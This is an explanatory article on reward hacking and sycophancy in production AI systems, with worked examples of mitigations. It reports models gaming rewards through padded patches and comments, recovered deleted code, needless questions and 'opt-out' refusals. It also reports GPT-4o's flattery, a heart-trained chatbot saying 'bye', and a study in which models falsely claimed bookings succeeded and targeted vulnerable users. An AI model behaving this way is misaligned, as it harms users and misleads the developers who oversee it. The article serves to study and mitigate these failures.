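Questions asked to avoid a penalty are harder to fix than the broken calls, since a question is sometimes the right response. Suppose an edit to a vague request has a 20% chance of success, and the user's answer would raise it to 60%. With Tab's illustrative rewards, editing immediately has an expected reward of −0.05, and asking first raises it to 0.35, before subtracting anything for interrupting the user. If the chance of success is already 58%, the question gains only 0.02 and probably isn't worth the user's time.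 A reward that ignores what follows the question scores it as zero in both cases.

With those rewards, though, the incentive to ask should reverse once an edit is likely enough to succeed. Jackson and colleagues write that it never did for Composer, because of "a particular quirk in our reward function". Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the problem through monitoring and modified the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

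Composer's developers do not describe the quirk, the new reward or the editing rate they were aiming for. One simple reward that would cause the problem subtracts 0.25 for an edit the user undoes and adds nothing for one the user keeps. Even an edit with a 90% chance of being kept would then score −0.025 on average, so asking a question, which scores zero, would always be better. This example is only a guess at the kind of error involved. A stable editing rate also doesn't show that Composer now asks at the right times, because a model could edit at a steady rate while asking about clear requests and guessing at vague ones.

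A measure of edit quality could easily fail to detect this exploit, or even improve because of it. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, and users have a 60% chance of keeping its edit on half of them and a 20% chance on the other half. If the model edits every time, users keep 40 edits on average, a success rate of 40%. If it asks questions on the harder half and never makes those edits, users keep only 30, but its success rate rises to 60%.

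Cursor's own results don't resolve this ambiguity. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, live training raised the measure "agent edit persists in codebase" by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the first figure is per edit or per request, or whether the tests came before or after they repaired the reward. The fall in dissatisfied messages is some evidence against widespread avoidance, since users who wanted code and got questions would probably have complained.

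Jackson and colleagues also argue that each attempted exploit in live training becomes, in effect, a bug report. Their two examples only partly support this. They found the unnecessary questions by watching the editing rate, not from user reports, and they don't say how they found the broken calls.

Shopify found a similar problem in Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants run their online shops. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes "opt-out hacking", in which the model explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting a difficult task. Sidekick's rewards came from automatic checks and language-model judges, not live user reactions. It was trained with GRPO, which already includes a same-task baseline. But a baseline doesn't help when the grader scores an explained refusal above an honest failure, as Shopify's judges presumably did.

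Sidekick also learned to give answers that looked valid but used the wrong data. When asked for customers whose account status was "enabled", it searched for customers with a tag containing that word. Tags can hold almost any text, so they were a convenient substitute for the correct field. In other cases, the model invented identifiers or used values that the database did not allow.

Shopify updated both the checks and the judges to recognise these failures. The accuracy of the syntax checks rose from about 93% to about 99%, and the judges' average correlation, apparently with human ratings, rose from 0.66 to 0.75. After the fixes, the quality of whole conversations matched that of the version trained only on example answers. This suggests that the fixes reversed the damage from reward hacking, but not that reinforcement learning improved conversations beyond the starting point.

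### Comments and extra patches

A model can also collect rewards for features that usually accompany good work, such as length. With the original Copilot, GitHub aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. By contrast, reinforcement learning over-optimised an early version of its newer completion model for longer completions, and the model added too many comments, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*.

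Adding comments is an easy way for a model to make code longer, because comments don't affect how a program runs and so can't normally stop it compiling or make it fail a test. GitHub limited comments and penalized unnecessary ones, but didn't publish the formula or the amount of padding before and after. The updated model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The 20% increase alone doesn't show that the padding was gone, because accepted comments also add to the character count.

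*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a later case in more detail. The model writes each response as a series of patches, each changing one place in the code. Multiple patches are useful because the editor can store the second and show it as soon as the user accepts the first. Early versions usually produced only one patch, so Microsoft's engineers tested a bonus for producing more.

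In one version, a response with two patches gained 0.1 and a response with three or more gained 0.2, provided that its format was acceptable and a language model scored its quality at 0.7 or higher. A response with one patch lost 0.1, however good it was. A model can pad its response and still meet the quality requirement. Suppose a single useful patch has a quality score of 0.9, which the penalty reduces to 0.8. If the model adds a trivial comment as a second patch and the quality score drops to 0.8, the bonus raises the total to 0.9, so the worse response earns more.

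The engineers also tried raising the quality score to the fourth power before applying smaller adjustments of +0.05 for two patches and −0.03 for one. The single patch then earns 0.63 and the padded response 0.46. Padding could still increase the reward, but only if the language model barely lowered the quality score for it.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares nine candidate models trained with some form of the bonus and nine trained without it. The engineers tested the models offline by having a language model judge their suggestions in recorded editing situations where users' reactions to earlier suggestions were known. The table shows the median for each group.

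| | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Patches per response | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Patch error rate | 0.73% | 0.56% |
| Acceptance rate, as judged offline | 30.7% | 34.4% |
| Rejection rate, as judged offline | 21.6% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances per rejection | 1.43 | 1.49 |

The bonus group produced more patches, as intended, but did worse on every measure of quality except the rejection rate. Its lower rejection rate may not be a real advantage, because the judge can also record that a model suggested nothing. Since the acceptance rate was lower too, the bonus group may have made no suggestion more often. Penalising single patches would encourage this, since a model that suggests nothing avoids the penalty. The medians aren't enough to confirm this, and rejection rates also varied more in the bonus group, from 19.2% to 26.5%, compared with 20.4% to 25.3% without the bonus.

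The engineers attribute the poorer quality to reward hacking because they saw models adding meaningless patches, such as trivial comments. They acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. There were few candidates, and the groups were unmatched and differed in more than the bonus, so the engineers make no statistical claims. The examples of trivial patches are good evidence that the exploit occurred, but the table isn't enough to determine how much of the gap it caused.

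Three candidates trained with both the bonus and new examples containing multiple edits reached live A/B tests. Results improved on the previous round, but dismissals were elevated and the engineers found other faults in the suggestions. Because the bonus and the examples were introduced together, the tests can't separate their effects.

The engineers dropped the bonus and relied on the language model that judged quality to control the number of patches. The final model from this phase averaged 1.30 patches per response, almost exactly their target of 1.3. Before reinforcement learning began, they had already reached that average by adjusting how many training examples contained several patches.

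They concluded that fixed rules are a brittle way to reward behaviour that involves trade-offs, but they still used rules for clear errors. When a later version of the model began repeating the line just before the insertion point, they added a check that marked such patches as invalid. Repeating that line is almost always a mistake, whereas a second patch may be useful or pointless depending on the code. The check improved performance on the relevant test cases, although one duplication failure remained in every version they evaluated.

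During simulated training of Composer 2, Cursor's engineers noticed that the model had begun to write long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used no tool except the terminal. They added rewards to correct such behaviour as it appeared. The technical report doesn't identify a cause, but the length penalty is a possible one. It combines thinking, tool calls and messages using unpublished weights, so reasoning may have been penalised less in a comment than in the model's normal thinking.

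### Answers left in the environment

A model can also receive a test-based reward for work it didn't do. To create tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor removed a feature from a working codebase, asked the model to write it again, and used the project's tests to check whether it had succeeded. In one case, the model found a leftover type-checking cache, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (the compiled form of a program) to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

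A human programmer who had lost some code might reasonably recover it the same way. It counts as reward hacking here because the task was meant to train the model to write the feature, and recovered code passes the same tests as rewritten code. Cursor found these cases using AI agents as monitoring tools, but doesn't say how it changed the tasks. The training was simulated, so no users were involved.

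### Exploits and repairs

| Exploit | Flaw in how outcomes were counted | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Composer sends a broken tool call on a task it will probably fail | The pipeline discarded invalid calls, so they cost nothing | Count broken calls as negative examples |
| Skywork's model runs out of space more often | Training discarded unfinished answers | Count unfinished answers as failures |
| Composer asks a question to avoid a risky edit | Unwritten code carried no penalty, and an undisclosed quirk kept the incentive from reversing | Change the reward (details unpublished) |
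| Sidekick explains why it can't help | Judges presumably scored refusals above failed attempts | Update the checks and judges |
| Sidekick searches customer tags instead of the correct field | The grader accepted a valid-looking search of the wrong data | Update the checks and judges |
| Copilot's completion model adds comments | Training favoured longer completions | Limit comments and penalise unnecessary ones |
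| Copilot's unified model adds trivial patches | A bonus rewarded the number of patches | Remove the bonus and let a language model judge the whole response |
| Composer 2.5 recovers deleted code from leftover files | Tests can't tell recovered code from rewritten code | Not disclosed |

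## What goes wrong when the reward is a user's approval?

A developer can count every outcome correctly and still train the wrong behaviour, because a model's output influences the user's reaction. A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by solving a problem or by telling the user they were right, and both clicks look the same in the data. Winning approval through flattery or agreement is usually called *sycophancy*.

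### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

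Changes that are harmless individually can cause a problem together. Suppose, in an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by 0.1 − 0.4w. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.15 leaves it ahead by 0.04. Two such changes raise w to 0.30 and put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

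OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI says only that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier, shorter postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more directly that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

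Before release, offline evaluations generally looked fine, though none of those required for deployment tracked sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one partly measured the reaction that the new reward had trained the model to produce. The test could show that the new version caused more approval, but not whether that approval still indicated the same thing as before.

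Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive numbers instead of the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users helped expose the problem, but only after the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, OpenAI could have released about 14 more updates between Thursday and Sunday.

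OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It can now block a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception based on qualitative evidence, even if the A/B results look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Neither postmortem includes a measurement of sycophancy before or after the update.

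### Meta's model of "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on a similar reward, the "love" reactions, or heart emojis, that people can attach to responses from its assistant, Meta AI. People leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team trained a reward model to predict them, using a million examples chosen so that 10% had received a heart.

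The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts had the strongest positive link with retention. The odds that a new user was still active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of their responses that received a heart was ten percentage points higher. The same difference in the share that received a thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds.

To test the reward model, the team used it to score the responses of ten chatbot versions to the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change in its rate of hearts in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but the offline score still agreed strongly with users' live reactions. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to help decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

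However, none of those ten versions had been optimised directly for hearts. Training a model on the score rewards it for exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so agreement across ordinary versions is weak evidence of how well the score works once it becomes the target. The team next trained three versions of Llama 3 that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each on about a million live prompts.

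| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version tended to end conversations for no reason. In one test, a user repeatedly typed gibberish, and the model said goodbye each time. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model had learned this association, so saying goodbye raised the policy's score.

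Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version already showed well over half of the increase in "bye", and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The moderate version's gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

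Farewells can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. If the extra "bye" messages were still twice as likely to receive a heart, they would raise the overall rate by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that the team noticed when reading responses. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

It is harder to say whether a cheerful tone is an exploit, since some people may simply prefer it. But *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives a reason for caution. In its experiments, training for warmth raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on the original prompts and by about 11 points when the prompt included a user's belief. The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it would have done little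 to prevent such errors.

The benefit was also small in absolute terms. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. Even if hearts caused people to come back, the correlation with retention would imply that the odds of returning rose by only about 0.02%. The helpfulness score, from a separate reward model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%.

### CharacterFlywheel and version 12

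Another Meta team decided against optimising user reactions directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model trained on paid annotators' comparisons of responses. The team also tried models that predicted user signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes.

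Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12. On prompts from user conversations, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, the figure was 43.7%. In the A/B test, people used the chatbot about as often as before (+0.05%), but those who used it engaged 2.9% less.

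Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted the reward model by moving towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim to keep both below 65%. They don't say how much weight the user-signal models had in training version 12, so the failure isn't clear evidence against those signals. But the team might not have spotted the problem from those signals either, because in a small study, scores for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

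The decision against direct optimisation also rests on four biases that the team found in the signal models:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the answer that follows it. The signal model therefore favours long answers over questions. Composer had the opposite fault, asking too many questions, but in both cases the reward ignored what a question leads to.
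- **Praise at the end.** Users tend to click thumbs-up as a conversation closes, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common. This is the same pattern that led the heart-trained model to say "bye".
- **Unequal ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses. If 90% of reactions were positive in romantic role-play and 50% in image generation, a signal model could predict reactions fairly well by recognising the topic, without assessing the response.
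- **Carry-over.** The signal models rely too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns, rather than on the latest response.

Some of these biases should do more damage than others. When training compares several responses to the same prompt, the topic and the earlier turns are the same for each, so errors due to them largely cancel out. Those errors still leave the signal model with less information about quality, and a response might earn a higher reward by steering the conversation towards romance. Farewells and long answers are more dangerous because they vary between responses to the same prompt, so training can reinforce them directly.

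The team kept the thumbs-up and continuation models only as additional scores for ranking samples. The training software generates several responses to a real user's prompt and picks the one with the highest score. If that score is high enough, the response joins a set of examples for the next model to imitate. This limits how much more common an exploit can become in one round of training. If 1% of responses contain a needless farewell and the software picks the best of four, at most about 4% of the selected examples can contain one, even if the scoring always favours farewells.

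Ranking alone isn't a complete safeguard, because repeated rounds can compound the effect. The model trained on heart reactions also learned from the best of four responses, and it still began saying "bye" over roughly 10,000 training steps. CharacterFlywheel is further protected because its main reward is still annotators' preferences.

Some drift in style has causes other than users' approval. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the policy was copying them from earlier turns in the conversation.

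### Manipulating a minority of users

A model could do more harm if it learned which users were easiest to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is small by 2026 standards, on approval from simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version, picked out those with the best and worst user feedback, and used them to update the model.

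In the first experiments, every user could be influenced to reward harmful behaviour. The model learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

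The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give the rest appropriate advice. It did so even in a variant that did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

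Even a small minority of vulnerable users can be enough for a model to learn to give them harmful encouragement. As a made-up example, suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve of sound advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time, while the other users approve of them 70% and 10% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns 69.2% approval overall, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 11.6%. Giving harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users earns 70.4%. A developer would see average approval rise by about one percentage point, while approval among vulnerable users tripled. Having few vulnerable users slows this learning but does not reverse it, provided the model can recognise them.

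Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They also had a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful. This filtering often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about success and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political scenarios, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

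Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy scenario, so a developer could easily have thought the safeguard was working. When shown conversations like those used in training, language-model judges could recognise open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler steering.

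### How far the simulation can be trusted

The experiment shows that training can produce targeting, but not how often it would in a real product. The researchers wrote the users' vulnerabilities into the simulation, and they call one scenario, in which users are happy after taking harmful advice, unrealistic. But they found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

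Later research gives more reason for caution about simulated users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training an agent against a language model that played the user with very little randomness. The agent kept earning high training rewards but became less robust because it had adapted to that simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with an agent's mistakes, which lets the agent pursue their approval instead of completing the task. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), instructing simulated users to be less polite moved 11 of 18 test tasks to a different difficulty category. Some of the manipulation in the 2024 experiment might therefore not work on people.

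*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a follow-up on who is affected, studies whether training on a mixed population of users changes how readily a model endorses people in general, or how well it distinguishes users who are at fault from those who aren't. It also cites theoretical work showing that when a user's type is hidden, preference learning optimises an average across types.

This suggests that the harm depends on what information the model has about each user. Without useful cues, the model might become slightly too agreeable with everyone, but with such cues it can limit its worst behaviour to the users who reward that behaviour. Memory of earlier conversations could supply these cues. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

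### Are live users a safeguard?

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives some support to the claim by Jackson and colleagues that live users are harder to fool than a benchmark. In the video app Kuaishou, direct feedback beat a reward model on time spent in the app, the team's most important metric, and on watch time and video views. The full A/B test results, given as changes from the previous recommender, are much less favourable to direct feedback.

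| | Kuaishou, reward model | Kuaishou, user feedback | Kuaishou Lite, reward model | Kuaishou Lite, user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.163% | +0.213% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.503% | +0.172% |
| Video views | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.457% | +0.056% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.798% | +4.008% |
| Follows | +7.265% | +2.007% | +12.242% | +4.421% |
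| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +11.284% | +3.958% |
| Saves | +1.856% | +1.401% | +4.468% | +1.731% |
| Forwards | +12.024% | +0.803% | +15.919% | +7.704% |

User feedback did better on only four of the 16 measures. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* explains that the reward model combined several objectives, while the feedback reward came mainly from how long people watched compared with their own history for videos of similar length. Each method improved what its reward emphasised, so the experiment can't show whether real reactions are generally safer than predicted ones.

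Direct feedback also worked much better when it included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations. Training only on videos the older system chose reduced video views on Kuaishou by 0.901% and comments by 4.982%. Adding OneRec's own choices turned these losses into gains of 0.716% and 6.392%.

The disagreement between Cursor and Meta may come down to how soon and how well users can judge an output. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and by then the programmer may have run the code. Someone who receives comforting but bad advice can approve of it at once and discover the harm much later. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve people's well-being, discusses reports of delusional spirals in which users took a chatbot's supportive language as part of the evidence that their beliefs were true. In such cases the user's approval is sincere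 but a poor guide to whether the response helped.

Early feedback is most useful when the important consequences are already visible. The simulated customer whose booking failed reacted immediately but couldn't see the error. Feedback a week later would have been more accurate because the customer would have noticed that there was no ticket. Similarly, programmers may not notice a security flaw until long after they have accepted the code.

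This explanation fits the coding, therapy and booking examples, but it fits CharacterFlywheel less well. People using a chatbot for entertainment can tell right away whether they are enjoying it, yet Nie and colleagues found their reactions unsafe to optimise. The biases CharacterFlywheel describes come more from when people click than from poor judgement. Tab records an acceptance or a rejection for every suggestion it shows, whereas only about one in a thousand Meta AI messages receives a heart, often at the end of a conversation.

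Another difference is that Cursor rewards users' actual reactions, while both Meta projects used models to predict them. A user who typed a greeting and got a goodbye probably wouldn't leave a heart, but a reward model could still reward the goodbye. Some of Meta's problems may therefore come from errors in the reward model, which direct feedback would avoid. These errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because the people who tried the GPT-4o update in the A/B test did seem to like it.

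Users who notice a problem may also stop providing feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who recognised sycophancy in ChatGPT and responded by using it only for practical tasks. If they stop having personal conversations with the model, feedback on those conversations comes increasingly from people who like the flattery or don't notice it.

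Optimizing for users' approval can also affect people who give no feedback, such as the creators of new videos. In a separate test in which OneRec-V2 handled every request, views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite, even though time in the app rose. The test compared OneRec-V2 with the whole previous system, so the reward may not have caused the drop. Whatever the cause, viewers who are enjoying a familiar kind of video have no reason to object that a new creator's work is missing.

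Composer's exploits don't settle the dispute either, because they relied on mistakes in how Cursor counted outcomes rather than on misleading the user. A better test would keep the product and the type of reaction the same and vary only the delay, for example by rewarding one model for edits that survive an hour and another for edits that survive a month. Cursor may soon face a version of this question, because Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages. They think feedback will be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished result. But longer tasks contain more steps that the user never sees, as with the failed booking.

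## How can the reward be changed so that exploits stop paying?

Developers who find an exploit often add a bonus or penalty to the reward, but the new term can also change which output gets the highest reward in ways they did not intend. A theorem from 1999 describes a kind of added reward that never has this effect.

### Potential-based shaping

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell studied extra rewards that speed up learning in tasks with many steps. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which rates how promising each situation is. When the model moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

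F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. In a coding task, Φ could be the number of tests that pass. With γ = 1, the formula adds 1 when an edit fixes a failing test and subtracts 1 when an edit breaks a passing one, so a model gains nothing by breaking a test and then repairing it. With a plain bonus of 1 for each newly passing test, the model could repeat that cycle forever and collect the bonus each time.

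The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel along the way. Over T steps, their discounted total is

γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential is zero once the task ends, so the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every task.

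A single code suggestion is a one-step task. The model sees the programmer's code, shows a suggestion or stays silent, and the task ends. The extra reward is then −Φ(s) whatever the model did, so it acts as a baseline that can reduce noise but can't favor one output over another.

For a model like Tab, any bonus that depends on the output can change which output is best, unless the bonus is too small to close the gap in reward between the best output and the one it favors. If a one-line fix earns an average reward of 0.60 and a padded version earns 0.55, a bonus of 0.04 for padding is harmless and a bonus of 0.06 makes padding the best choice. Copilot's bonus for extra patches carried this risk. But Composer's penalty for broken tool calls was useful because it changed which output was best.

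Shaping can help more with a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps, but it won't remove an exploit there either, because if the underlying reward favours the exploit, the shaped reward does too.

### Why more training can make things worse

A reward can rank most outputs correctly and still fail when training optimises it hard, a problem called *reward over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's judgements, then trained a policy to maximise the proxy's score. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

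An invented example shows how it happens. Before training, 70% of a model's answers are ordinary, 29.9% are good, and 0.1% contain a trick that the reward model overrates. The proxy scores for the three kinds are 0, 1 and 3, and their true values are 0, 1 and −1. Training maximises the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy (here, the model before training). The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

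π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β)

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its score, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation for the score.

| | Good answers | Answers with the trick | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 53.0% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
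| β = 0.5 | 66.7% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| β = 0.25 | 9.1% | 90.5% | 2.81 | −0.81 |

The exploit is so rare at first that early training mostly makes good answers more common. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see it rise steadily throughout training.

One way to limit the damage from exploits is to leave a fragile signal out of the reward. Meta's CharacterFlywheel team did this with predicted user reactions, which it used only for ranking. Three other remedies keep the proxy in the reward but reduce its influence where it is least reliable.

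### Bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have a ceiling, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method scores the policy's answer, subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

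The reward can be changed to the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores a point higher gets 0.73, and one that scores three points higher gets 0.95, so raising an already high score adds little reward.

In the invented example, the trick outscored an ordinary answer by three times as much as a good answer did. If ordinary answers are the reference, the curve reduces this to about twice as much. Suppose the developer also rescales β so that good answers gain on ordinary ones as fast as in the last row of the table. The trick then makes up 13% of answers instead of 91%, and the average true value is 0.71 instead of −0.81. But the curve doesn't change the order of the scores, so the trick still scores highest, and optimising even harder would make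 it common again.

Fu and colleagues also argue that very large rewards make training less stable. Their main experiments use PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Very large rewards make this prediction harder, and the critic's errors then make the policy's updates erratic.

The experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open model, trained on about 33,000 examples from a public dataset. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, so a 50% win rate means no change. It also graded the models on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

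| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average answer length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| S-shaped curve | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

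Clipping the reward failed completely, probably because the ceiling rises with the running average, so a policy that learns to exploit the reward model also raises its own limit. In a separate test, capping the score at a fixed value reduced reward hacking.

On a second dataset, three of four models trained with the unmodified reward hacked it, and two of those then collapsed. The S-shaped curve kept all three stable. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with either reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint in a run. It mainly reduces the loss when a developer stops training too late. This could matter a good deal for a model in continuous live training, which has no natural stopping point.

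The researchers did not test the method on live users. Two of them compared 200 pairs of answers by hand and preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the language model's rate of 68.5%.

The benefit may also be smaller for code suggestions. The effect was weaker with GRPO, which has no critic, and Copilot's 2026 model was also trained without one, using a same-task baseline instead. A reward of 0.75 for acceptance and −0.25 for rejection is already bounded, so a ceiling would be more useful for any part of the reward that grows with the length of the accepted code.

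### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The KL penalty works well with a bounded reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of the trick against any other answer by at most e^(1/β). Without a bound, there is no such limit. Fu and colleagues cite work by Kwa and colleagues showing that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are relatively common. A policy can then raise its average reward a lot by putting a little probability on outputs with enormous scores.

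Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average over the reference policy's outputs of (π / π_ref − 1)²

They prove that optimising a proxy with this kind of penalty can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward. A short derivation shows where such a guarantee comes from. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's outputs, and assume it is positive. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. After training, the average error can't exceed √χ². So if training raises the average proxy reward by P, the average true reward rises by at least

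(P − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²) / ρ

If the proxy reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward and rises by 0.5, the true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.175 when the policy has moved a distance (√χ²) of 0.6. At a distance of 1, the bound falls to −0.125 and no longer rules out harm. A proxy gain is therefore more trustworthy when the policy has moved less to get it.

The χ² divergence grows especially fast when a rare output becomes common. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the trick's share of answers from 12.2% to 90.5%. The trick's contribution to the KL divergence grows about tenfold, from 0.6 to 6, while its contribution to χ² grows more than fiftyfold, from 15 to about 820.

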